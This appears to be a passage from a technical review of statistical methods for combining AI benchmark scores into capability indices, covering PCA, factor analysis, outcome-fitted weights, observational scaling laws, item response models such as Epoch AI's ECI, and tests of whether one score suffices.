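These results are asymptotic, so they are exact only in the limit where the numbers of indicators and models both grow without bound while their ratio stays fixed. Ten indicators and 20 models are far from that limit. A real table of this size has no sharp threshold at β = 0.71, and the entry of 0 means "little better than weights picked at random". Random weights on these ten indicators would typically correlate about 0.2 with the factor, positively or negatively, the same as a single indicator. The formulas also assume that the models are independent draws, but AI models come in families and successive versions, so 20 of them may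 provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

A plain average can find a factor that PCA cannot because it uses what the analyst knows beforehand. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), if the true weights could point in any direction with equal probability, no method can estimate them usefully below the threshold. But if the analyst has scored every column so that higher means more capable, all the loadings should be positive, and equal weights make use of this.

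The bottom row of the table is most relevant to familiar capability benchmarks, whose loadings are usually high. In that row, equal and estimated weights are about equally accurate. The top row is closer to what we might expect for early signs of danger, where each indicator is weak and few models have been tested.

### Equal weights and factor analysis

Equal weights are not estimated from the data, so they cannot overfit, but using them assumes that every indicator points the right way and has a roughly similar loading. If five indicators have loadings of 0.6 and the other five 0.1, the equally weighted average correlates 0.77 with the factor. PCA weights would reach 0.86, given enough models to estimate them well. With ten loadings of 0.4, forgetting to reverse one column lowers the correlation from 0.81 to 0.74. PCA with enough models would correct the mistake by giving that column a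 negative weight.

Factor analysis looks similar to PCA but starts from the model in which each indicator equals λf + e, with an error of its own. It estimates the loadings from the correlations between different indicators and leaves the errors out of the factor. In the example with ten indicators, it would infer from pairwise correlations of 0.16 that each loading is 0.4, not the 0.49 that PCA gives. The best weights for estimating the factor are then proportional to

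λ / (1 − λ²)

This formula gives much more weight to precise indicators. A test with a loading of 0.95 gets about seven times the weight of one with a loading of 0.7. That is appropriate if the 0.95 is accurate, but when it is estimated from only a few models, it may be high by chance, and the composite then depends largely on one test.

Factor analysis gives an impossible result for the five models above. With three indicators and one factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the squared loading of coding must be 0.65 × 0.25/0.15, or 1.08. That makes the loading 1.04, but it is a correlation and cannot exceed 1. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. Software often sets the test's error to zero in such cases, which would reduce the composite to the coding score alone. The cause could be the tiny sample or the assumption of a single factor with independent errors. Tests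 that share questions also violate that assumption, and the estimated factor may then just reflect the shared questions.

Factor analysis is a good choice when an analyst has many models, has removed near-duplicates and wants to know how good each indicator is. With a few dozen models, equal weights seem the safer default, and PCA is a useful check. If the two give different rankings, the analyst should find out which test causes the difference.

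### Weights fitted to an outcome

These methods use only the score table. Sometimes the analyst also has data on an outcome the composite is supposed to predict, such as success on costly tests of long, independent work, and can choose the weights to predict that outcome. Let r be the column of correlations between each indicator and the outcome.

- Partial least squares makes the weights of its first component proportional to r. An indicator counts in proportion to its own correlation with the outcome, whatever the other indicators contain.
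- Scaled PCA first multiplies each standardised indicator by its slope in a regression of the outcome on that indicator alone. It then runs PCA on the rescaled table, so indicators that predict the outcome have more variance and attract more weight.
- Ridge regression predicts the outcome from all the indicators at once, with a penalty κ on large weights. Its solution is w = (R + κI)⁻¹r, where I is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With κ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to r, the same as in partial least squares.

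Suppose an outcome correlates 0.5 with the maths test in the worked example, 0.7 with coding and 0.1 with vision. The methods then give these weights, all scaled to length 1:

| Method | Maths | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| First principal component | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Partial least squares, first component | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Scaled PCA, first component | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
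| Ridge regression, κ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.11 | 0.99 | −0.12 |

Ordinary regression gives maths little weight because maths scores add little predictive information beyond coding scores. It also gives vision a negative weight, so a model that improved at vision would lose points. That may be acceptable in a forecast, but it would be hard to defend in a capability index.

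Fitting weights to an outcome makes overfitting much easier. If ten indicators are pure noise, ordinary regression on 20 models will on average appear to explain 10/19, or 53%, of the variation in the outcome. Ridge regression reduces the problem if the penalty is large enough, and analysts usually choose the penalty by testing predictions on models left out of the fit. Partial least squares and scaled PCA estimate one slope at a time, which makes them more stable than ordinary regression, but noise indicators that happen to match the outcome still gain weight. The only convincing check is to predict the outcome for models not used to choose the weights, the indicators or the penalty.

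Economists have used such methods for years because they often have more data series than they can put into a regression. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, explain why ordinary PCA can miss useful predictors. Gaps between interest rates of different maturities, and between yields on corporate and other bonds, are among the most reliable predictors of growth and recessions. But they affect only a few of the series in a large economic dataset and explain little of its total variance, so PCA puts them into minor components that forecasters often discard. The same could happen with AI tests. If three tests out of forty detect a dangerous tendency that is unrelated to general capability, the first component will give them almost no weight.

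Hounyo and Li argue that scaled PCA is only a partial remedy, because it shrinks irrelevant series without removing them, and the noise from many such series adds up. Their method scales the series, keeps only those most correlated with the outcome, extracts one component, removes its influence and repeats. They tested it on eight quarterly US targets, including growth, inflation and unemployment, using over 1,500 monthly predictors. They report that it forecast better than the PCA-based methods and other benchmarks they tried, at horizons from one quarter to two years. They acknowledge that no method, including theirs, can consistently recover an extremely weak factor.

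Gao and Tsay obtained a more modest result with 123 US economic series. Their version of scaled PCA also uses past values of each series, and its forecasts were comparable to or better than those of common alternatives. In both papers the researchers tested their own method, which usually favours it a little. Still, the direction of the results is plausible, because weights that take the target into account should improve a forecast.

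This evidence applies to AI with two reservations. Economists have decades of monthly data, while an AI score table may have only a few dozen complete rows. The best weights also change. Hounyo and Li found that the COVID-19 crisis clearly altered which series were useful, and Gao and Tsay's method can produce different weights for forecasts one month and one year ahead. A composite fitted to an outcome therefore measures likely success at one thing in one period. Someone who wants a general index may prefer weights that depend less on the choice of outcome.

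### Observational scaling laws

An early and influential application of PCA to AI benchmarks combined both approaches, taking components from the score table and then fitting them to outcomes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how larger models would perform without training any. A scaling law is a formula that links performance to training computation. Such laws work best within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues proposed measuring capability directly from benchmarks so that models from different families could share one law.

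The researchers collected 77 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. Eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. Because the models were open, the researchers could run many of the missing tests themselves, leaving less than 1% of the scores missing.

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues describe the first as general capability, a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second, which they call reasoning, emphasises mathematics and coding. The third mainly reflects programming. They cite two earlier analyses with similar results. David Ilić attributed 85% of the variation on two leaderboards to one factor, and Burnell and colleagues attributed 82% of the variation on another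 set of tests to three factors.

The 80% depends partly on how the scores were scaled and which models were sampled. Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not standardise them, reasoning that most already lay between 0 and 1. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, run from 27% to 89% in their data, while those on TruthfulQA run only from 32% to 60%. A test with a narrow range adds little to the total variance, so the first component can explain most of that variance even if it captures the test poorly. The sample also mixes very weak and fairly strong models, which makes a large first component likely.

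Their stronger evidence comes from predictions. Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, with a fit (R²) above 0.9, though several families contain only two to four models, for which a good fit is easy to get. For other tasks they fitted an S-shaped curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

Here p is a model's accuracy on the new task and S₁ to S₃ are its three component scores. The full version also allows the curve's lower limit to vary. Using three components instead of eight benchmarks leaves fewer weights to fit, which limits overfitting. In the standard test, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the accuracy of the other 30. They ran the PCA on the 47 alone, so the stronger models did not influence the component weights.

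They made three kinds of prediction:

- Some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The component scores predicted the rise on four such tasks far better than training computation did. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers removed the mathematics benchmark and fitted only models with a quarter of the usual computation limit, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy.
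- On two tests of models working as agents, which take many steps and use tools, they held out the top 10% of models. That left GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but one or two models are thin evidence. In a further check that held out 20% of the models on one of these tests, the curve underestimated the stronger models somewhat.
- They predicted how much models would gain on school mathematics problems from writing out their reasoning step by step. The gains for stronger models followed the curve fitted to weaker ones, and training computation was a less reliable guide.

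Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model in the original fit. The predictions were reasonably accurate, although those for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. This check is better evidence than the original tests because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that did not yet exist.

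Using three components gave the most reliable predictions across all the tasks. The second and third hold only about 17% of the variance, but they contain information that a single score discards. On both agent tests, for example, the fitted weights gave programming a large role. Similarly, with the bond spreads used in economic forecasting, a small share of the variance accounts for much of the predictive power.

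The main later criticism is that the first component largely stands in for model size. Kearns (2025) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Size affects every benchmark, so it dominates the shared variance, and PCA cannot separate it from ability. Kearns also objects that PCA ignores measurement error, so the components fit quirks of the particular benchmarks. His alternative uses size to help predict a set of abilities, then uses those abilities to predict the scores, allowing for error. He reports that, on results from a public leaderboard, it predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

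The better predictions are a good reason to take the criticism seriously, though they come from one leaderboard and from the model's own creator. The claim about size is harder to assess, because if larger models are more capable, any good measure of capability will correlate with size. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, the components predicted new tasks better than parameter counts did, so they must capture information besides size. But a measure could pass that test and still underrate a small, well-trained model. Comparing models of the same size would be a more direct check, since a component that was only a proxy for size could not tell them apart.

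## Scoring models that took different tests

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete score table, but tables of AI benchmarks are mostly empty. Running every test on every model would not help much, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or near 100%. GPT-2, released in 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath. Today's best models would all score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

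An item response model can compare AI models that took different tests because it estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time. Education researchers developed the approach to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI likens the result to chess ratings, which can be given to puzzles as well as players.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The ECI uses the equation

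score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the equation gives the logit of the score s:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

So if we know the slope, we can use each score to calculate the distance between a model's capability and a test's difficulty. For example, Epoch AI records that GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The same C has to account for both scores, so the fit should put the competition's difficulty below C and FrontierMath's above it.

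The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
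| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the logit equation. The logit of 80% is 1.39 and the logit of 20% is −1.39, so they differ by 2.77. Dividing that difference by 0.08 gives 35 points, and dividing it by 0.21 gives 13.

Near ECI 145, scores differ more between models on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but the reverse is true at much higher ECIs. Between ECI 160 and 165, the expected score rises by about 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML, because ARC-AGI is nearly saturated by then. Ho and colleagues explain how steeply a benchmark's score rises with capability by how much its tasks vary in difficulty. When the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability lets a model solve most of them, so the score rises faster than it would if their difficulty varied widely.

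### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose an old model and a new one have each taken a different test, and a third model has taken both tests. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Bridge | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Old scores 50% on test X, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Bridge scores 88% on test X, a logit of 2, so its capability is 20 points (2/0.1) above the test's difficulty. Bridge scores 27% on test Y, a logit of −1, so it is 10 points below that test. Test Y is therefore 30 points harder than test X. New scores 73% on test Y, a logit of 1, so it is 10 points above test Y and 40 points above Old.

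The same numbers predict the missing scores. Old should get about 5% on test Y, and New should get about 98% on test X. These predictions could be wrong, but anyone who runs the tests can check them.

A real score table has many such chains, and they never agree exactly. Fitting the model means finding the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all the scores together. The fit uses no release dates or training computation, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores. Because all the values are estimated together, new results can shift the estimate for a model that nobody has retested. A cited estimate can therefore go out of date, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which AI models academic papers evaluate, used a frozen copy of the April 2026 data.

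### How anchor models set the scale

The gap of 40 points depended on the assumed slope of 0.1. If both slopes had been 1, the same four scores would have given a gap of 4. In general, dividing every C and D by some number and multiplying every α by it leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every C and D, because only the difference C − D enters the equation. The scores don't determine the scale's unit or its zero, so the analyst has to choose both.

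Thermometer makers faced the same problem and solved it with two fixed points. Epoch AI does this with two anchor models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a fit gives them the raw capabilities C_S and C_G, then a model with raw capability C gets

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

Ho and colleagues instead anchored their scale to a benchmark, WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, GPT-5 2.65 and the original GPT-4 1.60. Putting these into the formula gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125. Epoch AI's September 2026 table, based on newer data, lists it at 126.2.

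Epoch AI accordingly warns that an ECI value means nothing by itself. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Differences are meant to be comparable, so a gain from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. This is true by construction, because ten points add the same amount to the logit of a benchmark score wherever the model starts.

The data only weakly support the S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fit about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. With the straight line, equal steps in capability mean equal percentage-point gains between those limits. The two versions should rarely rank models differently, but they can differ on whether one gap between models is larger than another.

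Other scales define their unit differently. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts the ECI but needs only one anchor. It places the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and sets one logit equal to ten points, so an agent ten points above a task's difficulty should pass it 73% of the time. By contrast, one logit on the ECI scale is 12.5 points for WeirdML but 4.8 for ARC-AGI. The time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit from outside the tests. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it has no such unit, but its numbers are harder to interpret as a result.

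### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted their model by least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a penalty of strength 0.1 on the squares of the parameters. The penalty discourages extreme values that only a few scores support. After fixing two values for WinoGrande, they estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points.

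Epoch AI's current method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior for each parameter, which describes how plausible each value is before any scores are considered. It then uses the scores to work out which combinations of values remain plausible.

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI's current method |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each parameter | One best value | A distribution of plausible values |
| Treatment of a 5-point miss | The same for every score | Depends on the benchmark's noise and the expected score |
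| Limits on extreme values | Penalty on squared parameters | Shared prior for slopes, flat priors for capability and difficulty |
| Models included | At least four scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the loss rises by 5% | 90% credible interval |

The method's likelihood, the formula for how probable each score is, uses a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Let μ be the expected score from the equation. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of

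2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, estimated separately for each benchmark. The two parameters of the beta distribution are then μν and (1 − μ)ν, with ν = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²).

If σ_b is 0.1, then ν is 24. A model with an expected score of 50% has a standard deviation of 10 points, so a result of 45% is half a standard deviation too low. A model with an expected score of 98% has a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, so a result of 93% is 1.8 standard deviations too low. Least squares penalizes the two misses equally. The beta version seems more realistic, because scores have less room to vary near 0% and 100%. But it makes the fit sensitive to small errors there, such as a few faulty questions that hold every strong model below 100%. A separate noise level for each benchmark also lets erratic benchmarks count for less, which the least-squares version did not allow.

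The priors for capability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale whose typical slope is 1. Gaining one raw unit takes a model from 50% to 73% on a typical test, so this range hardly constrains the estimates. Slopes have a lognormal prior, which keeps them positive, and the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes vary. Epoch AI's initial guess for that spread is 0.5, which would put about two-thirds of slopes within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. If a benchmark has few scores, the prior keeps its slope close to the typical value.

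The flat priors are another reason to require four scores between 10% and 90%, since they would not limit how low the estimate could go for a model that scored near 0% on everything. Models that meet the requirement keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian version some time after late 2025, when Ho and colleagues described the ECI as an application of their own approach with a different scale. The switch may have come very recently. Many estimates in the September 2026 table lie close to one end of their intervals. GPT-4o mini, for instance, is at 126.9 in an interval from 121.0 to 128.7. That would be surprising for the mean of a Bayesian distribution but is common when analysts get intervals by refitting the model to resampled data. This evidence is indirect, and Epoch AI could have made the switch earlier in 2026.

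### Reading the intervals

A 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a model's distribution. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside. The interval does not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that all the benchmarks share a bias.

The anchors have no interval because Epoch AI rescales every set of plausible values to put the anchors at exactly 130 and 150. GPT-5's capability is still uncertain, but if GPT-5 was lucky on its tests, the resulting error appears in the scores of other models. Uncertainty also tends to grow with distance from the anchors, because any error in the raw gap between them stretches or shrinks the entire scale.

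The September table shows how much the width can vary:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |

The interval for Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from Alibaba, is 17 points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers more than a year of progress at the frontier. Claude Fable 5 has a higher estimated score than GPT-5.5 Pro, but their intervals are nearly the same and the order is undecided. Overlap between intervals is only a rough guide to the order, because errors in the scale shift both scores together. The Bayesian method produces thousands of sets of plausible values, and counting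 how often one model comes out ahead across them is a better check.

### When few models link the tests

The chain from Old to New assumed both slopes were known, but in practice the fit has to estimate them, and one bridge model isn't enough to do that. Suppose a second bridge model scores 73% on test X, which puts it 10 points below the first. If it scores 12% on test Y, its logit there is −2, one lower than the first bridge model's, so test Y also has a slope of 0.1 and the gap between Old and New is 40 points. If it scores 5% on test Y instead, its logit is nearly two lower than the first model's, so the slope is about 0.2 and the gap shrinks to 30.

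Without a second bridge model, the estimated gap depends on the prior for test Y's slope. If that slope could plausibly be up to 1.65 times higher or lower than 0.1, the gap could be anywhere from 32 to 53 points, even if all four scores were free of error. With no bridge model at all, the old models and tests could shift together up or down the scale relative to the new ones without changing any prediction. The fit might still produce an estimate, but it would reflect the prior or the penalty.

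The bridge model's scores should also be well away from 0% and 100% on both tests. If Bridge had scored 98% on test X, one more percentage point would have moved it up 7 points on the scale, compared with only 0.4 at 50%. A model that gets almost everything right on the old test and almost everything wrong on the new one is therefore a poor link, even if both tests were run carefully.

When Ho and colleagues relaxed their minimum of four scores per model, most estimates changed little, but more models came out implausibly high or low. They consider their estimates for models from before 2023 especially unreliable, because the data include only a handful of those models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar model to adjust AI prices for quality, requires each benchmark to have at least ten scores from each side of 1 July 2024, and a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage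 points among the later models' scores. These requirements make it more likely that every benchmark links old models to new ones and still separates the new ones, but they exclude the newest and hardest tests until those tests meet them.

### When every score is close to zero

When all models fail a new benchmark, their scores contain almost no information for estimating its difficulty and slope. Suppose a model at ECI 150 scores 1%, which is a logit of −4.6. A difficulty of 207 fits that score perfectly if the slope is 0.08, like WeirdML's, but so does a difficulty of 172 if the slope is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's.

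Suppose a later model, which other tests place at 165, scores 30%. The two scores together imply a slope of 0.25 and a difficulty of 168. An analyst who had published the estimate of 207 would have to lower it by nearly 40 points because of one result.

Capability estimates are usually distorted less, because the curve is so flat near zero that failing an impossible test barely lowers a model's estimated capability. The risk of a large error comes when a model first succeeds on the test. If the fit still held the difficulty at 207 and the slope at 0.08, a score of 30% on that test alone would give a capability estimate of 196. In a joint fit, the model's other scores would bring this estimate down, but a model with few other scores could be rated much too high for a while.

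### When the test set-up changes

The equation has no term for the test set-up, so a better scaffold looks the same as a better model. The size of the resulting error depends on the benchmark's slope. A rise in score from 50% to 60% implies a gain of 5 capability points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but only 2 points on one with a slope of 0.21. Each capability estimate draws on several benchmarks, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

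An error in a bridge model's score spreads to other models. Suppose Bridge scored 27% on test Y with an old scaffold, while New used an improved one. If Bridge would have scored 38% with the improved scaffold, test Y should be only 25 points above test X, and New only 35 points above Old. The mismatch adds 5 points to New and to every other model that relies on the same link. Those models' scores on test Y would still all look consistent with one another.

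Differences in test set-up are hard to avoid. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, Epoch AI had run only five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. The rest came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different scaffolds. If the old and new set-ups have separate columns in the score table, and several models have scores in both, the fit can estimate how much easier the new set-up is.

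### What benchmark averages leave out

In education, an item response model normally uses answers to individual questions (the "items"). The ECI instead uses an AI model's average score on each benchmark, which loses information about which questions the model got right and can distort the scale.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions with a difficulty of 120 and 50 hard ones with a difficulty of 160. Each question has a slope of 0.2. An analyst who sees only the averages might fit a single S-curve with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.055, which matches the models at 120 and 160 exactly. The other models come out wrong:

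| True capability | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average | Capability inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 120 |
| 130 | 88% | 0% | 44% | 136 |
| 150 | 100% | 12% | 56% | 144 |
| 160 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 160 |
| 170 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 190 |

The 20-point gap between 130 and 150 shrinks to 8, and the 10-point gap between 160 and 170 grows to 30. Most real benchmarks have a more even mix of difficulties, so they should distort the scale less. But many contain a large block of routine questions and a few very hard ones, and on those, someone looking only at the averages could see a slowdown or a jump that never happened.

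An average score also doesn't show how many questions it is based on. For a model that gets half the questions right, the sampling error is 3.6 percentage points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond but only 0.4 on the roughly 16,000 of MMLU. The least-squares fit weights both averages equally. The Bayesian fit can assign them different noise levels, but it has to infer those levels from the scatter of the scores.

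Models' answers to individual questions allow a finer analysis than their average scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives each question its own difficulty and slope, plus a fixed guessing floor of 1/k for a question with k options. It counts a question as saturated once the three most capable models from the previous half-year all answer it correctly. An analyst can then drop the saturated questions and keep the rest, rather than having to keep or drop the whole benchmark.

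Giving each question its own difficulty and slope requires many more parameters. MMLU would need about 32,000, and a hundred or so models are too few to estimate each of them well. *Messier* (2026), a collection of task-level results from many agent benchmarks, uses a simpler version called the Rasch model, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope. The resulting ranking of 74 models agrees with their ranking by ECI score. This is reassuring, though any sensible method should rank recent models above old ones. *Messier* compared only ranks, so we can't tell from this result whether the gaps between models are right.

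Marking an answer right or wrong doesn't record how close it came. *FrontierCS 2* uses two results from each run in its index: whether the agent beat a human reference solution on each of the task's measures, and how far its final score was above or below the reference. A near miss then counts for more than an attempt that falls far short. The index and the plain pass rate rank the agents almost identically, as we would expect when all the agents attempt the same tasks.

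## Testing whether one score is enough and what it predicts

The ECI's equation gives every AI model a single capability score, even if one number doesn't describe the model's benchmark scores well. Analysts can check whether it does in two ways. A structural test counts how many factors are needed to explain the correlations in the score table. A predictive test withholds some data, such as the scores on one benchmark, and measures how accurately the composite predicts it. Zhu ran both tests on the same table, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and got conflicting results.

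The table holds 96 model configurations, each with scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' answers to professional tasks head to head. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model has to serve a simulated customer by using tools and following company policy. Zhu wanted to know whether these four tests measure something that a general score misses. He fixed four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds only 59 minutes before capturing the data, and the evidence for that timing is his own computer's file record.

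### Counting factors with parallel analysis

PCA on twelve benchmarks always produces twelve components, and some will look large by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, compares them with components from random data:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of the same size with independent random numbers and compute its eigenvalues.
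3. Repeat the second step many times, and note the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep each factor whose real eigenvalue exceeds the matching percentile, and stop at the first one that falls short.

In Zhu's table, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance, compared with a 95th percentile of 1.79 in the random tables. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the test kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found one factor, using 156 models and ten benchmarks.

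Failing to reach 1.57 is poor evidence against a second factor, because a very large first factor makes that threshold hard to reach. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so the first leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven, and a second factor would need 64% of that to reach 1.57. A fairer comparison would use random tables that already contain one strong factor. If all twelve benchmarks had equal loadings on that factor, chance would raise the second eigenvalue to only about 0.4, less than half the actual value. Unequal loadings could explain some of the difference, so this result only hints at a second factor.

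The number of factors also depends on how many models are in the table. Kearns applied parallel analysis to 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and kept five factors. With that many models, the largest eigenvalue from pure noise is only about 1.14, which means parallel analysis can keep much weaker factors than it could with fewer models. His indicators were also narrower, covering single skills such as counting objects or detecting sarcasm. We therefore can't conclude that his models have five abilities while Zhu's have one.

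The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. On Zhu's data, a criterion that rewards a closer fit to the correlations selected four factors. Zhu also cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a more lenient rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. A count of factors is hard to interpret without knowing the sample size and the rule.

### Predicting a benchmark the composite has not seen

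The predictive test avoids the question of how many factors are real. If several numbers forecast a hidden benchmark better than one number does, then one number has lost useful information. Zhu used a procedure called leave-one-benchmark-out prediction:

1. Choose an economic benchmark as the target and remove its column from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
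3. Using only the other four groups, standardise the remaining eleven benchmarks and estimate the factors.
4. On the same four groups, fit a formula that predicts the target, and tune its settings by splitting those groups again.
5. Apply the weights and the formula to the group set aside, and record the errors.
6. Repeat until every group has been set aside once, then move to the next target.

Such tests often go wrong at the third step. If an analyst estimated the factors from all 96 configurations, the models under test would influence the weights, and the errors would look smaller than they should.

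The errors in the table below are measured in standard deviations of the target and averaged over the four economic benchmarks. Guessing the target's average for every model would give an error of about 1.

| What the prediction used | Typical error | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Plain mean of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
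| First factor of a three-factor solution | 0.950 | 11% |
| All three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| All three factors plus details of the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Three factors predict only slightly better than the plain mean, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain is almost the same (0.038) when Zhu keeps one row for each of 89 base models, so it doesn't come from near-identical settings of the same model appearing in both the training and test groups. The gain is positive for all four targets, although the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. It also grows with the number of factors, from 0.021 with two to 0.059 with five.

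One score therefore loses some information, but not much. This is compatible with the structural result because a second factor must explain a large share of the remaining variance to pass parallel analysis, whereas a predictive test can distinguish a gain of only a few hundredths from zero.

The gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. The eleven predictors for GDPval still include the other three economic tests, and those for Terminal-Bench v2.1 include Terminal-Bench Hard, a harder set of tasks of the same kind. The average gain was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, at 0.048, so what the single score misses is not specific to paid work. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, which Zhu acknowledges he didn't run.

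Even the three factors predict some scores poorly. They predicted 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, but Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored notably below its own. Someone choosing between models for professional work would want the GDPval score itself.

### Why the first factor predicted so badly

A single factor has an error of 0.950, about twice the 0.474 for a plain mean of the same benchmarks. The most likely explanation is how the factor was scored, which Zhu describes in an appendix without drawing this conclusion.

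After extracting three factors, he rotated them, which means replacing them with combinations that each relate strongly to a few benchmarks and so are easier to name. The first became a factor for agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. Rotated factors can still correlate strongly with one another, because a capable model tends to do well on all of them. When they do, the scoring formula in the predictive test in effect subtracts from each factor what it shares with the others.

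Suppose there are only two factors, f₁ and f₂, with a correlation of 0.7. The formula gives a score for the first that is proportional to

f₁ − 0.7f₂

A model one standard deviation above average on both factors gets a new score of 0.3. A model that is equally good on the first factor but only average on the second gets 1, although it is less capable overall. The new score's correlation with the sum of the two factors is only 0.39, compared with 0.92 for f₁. It has lost most of the information about general capability and mainly measures specialisation.

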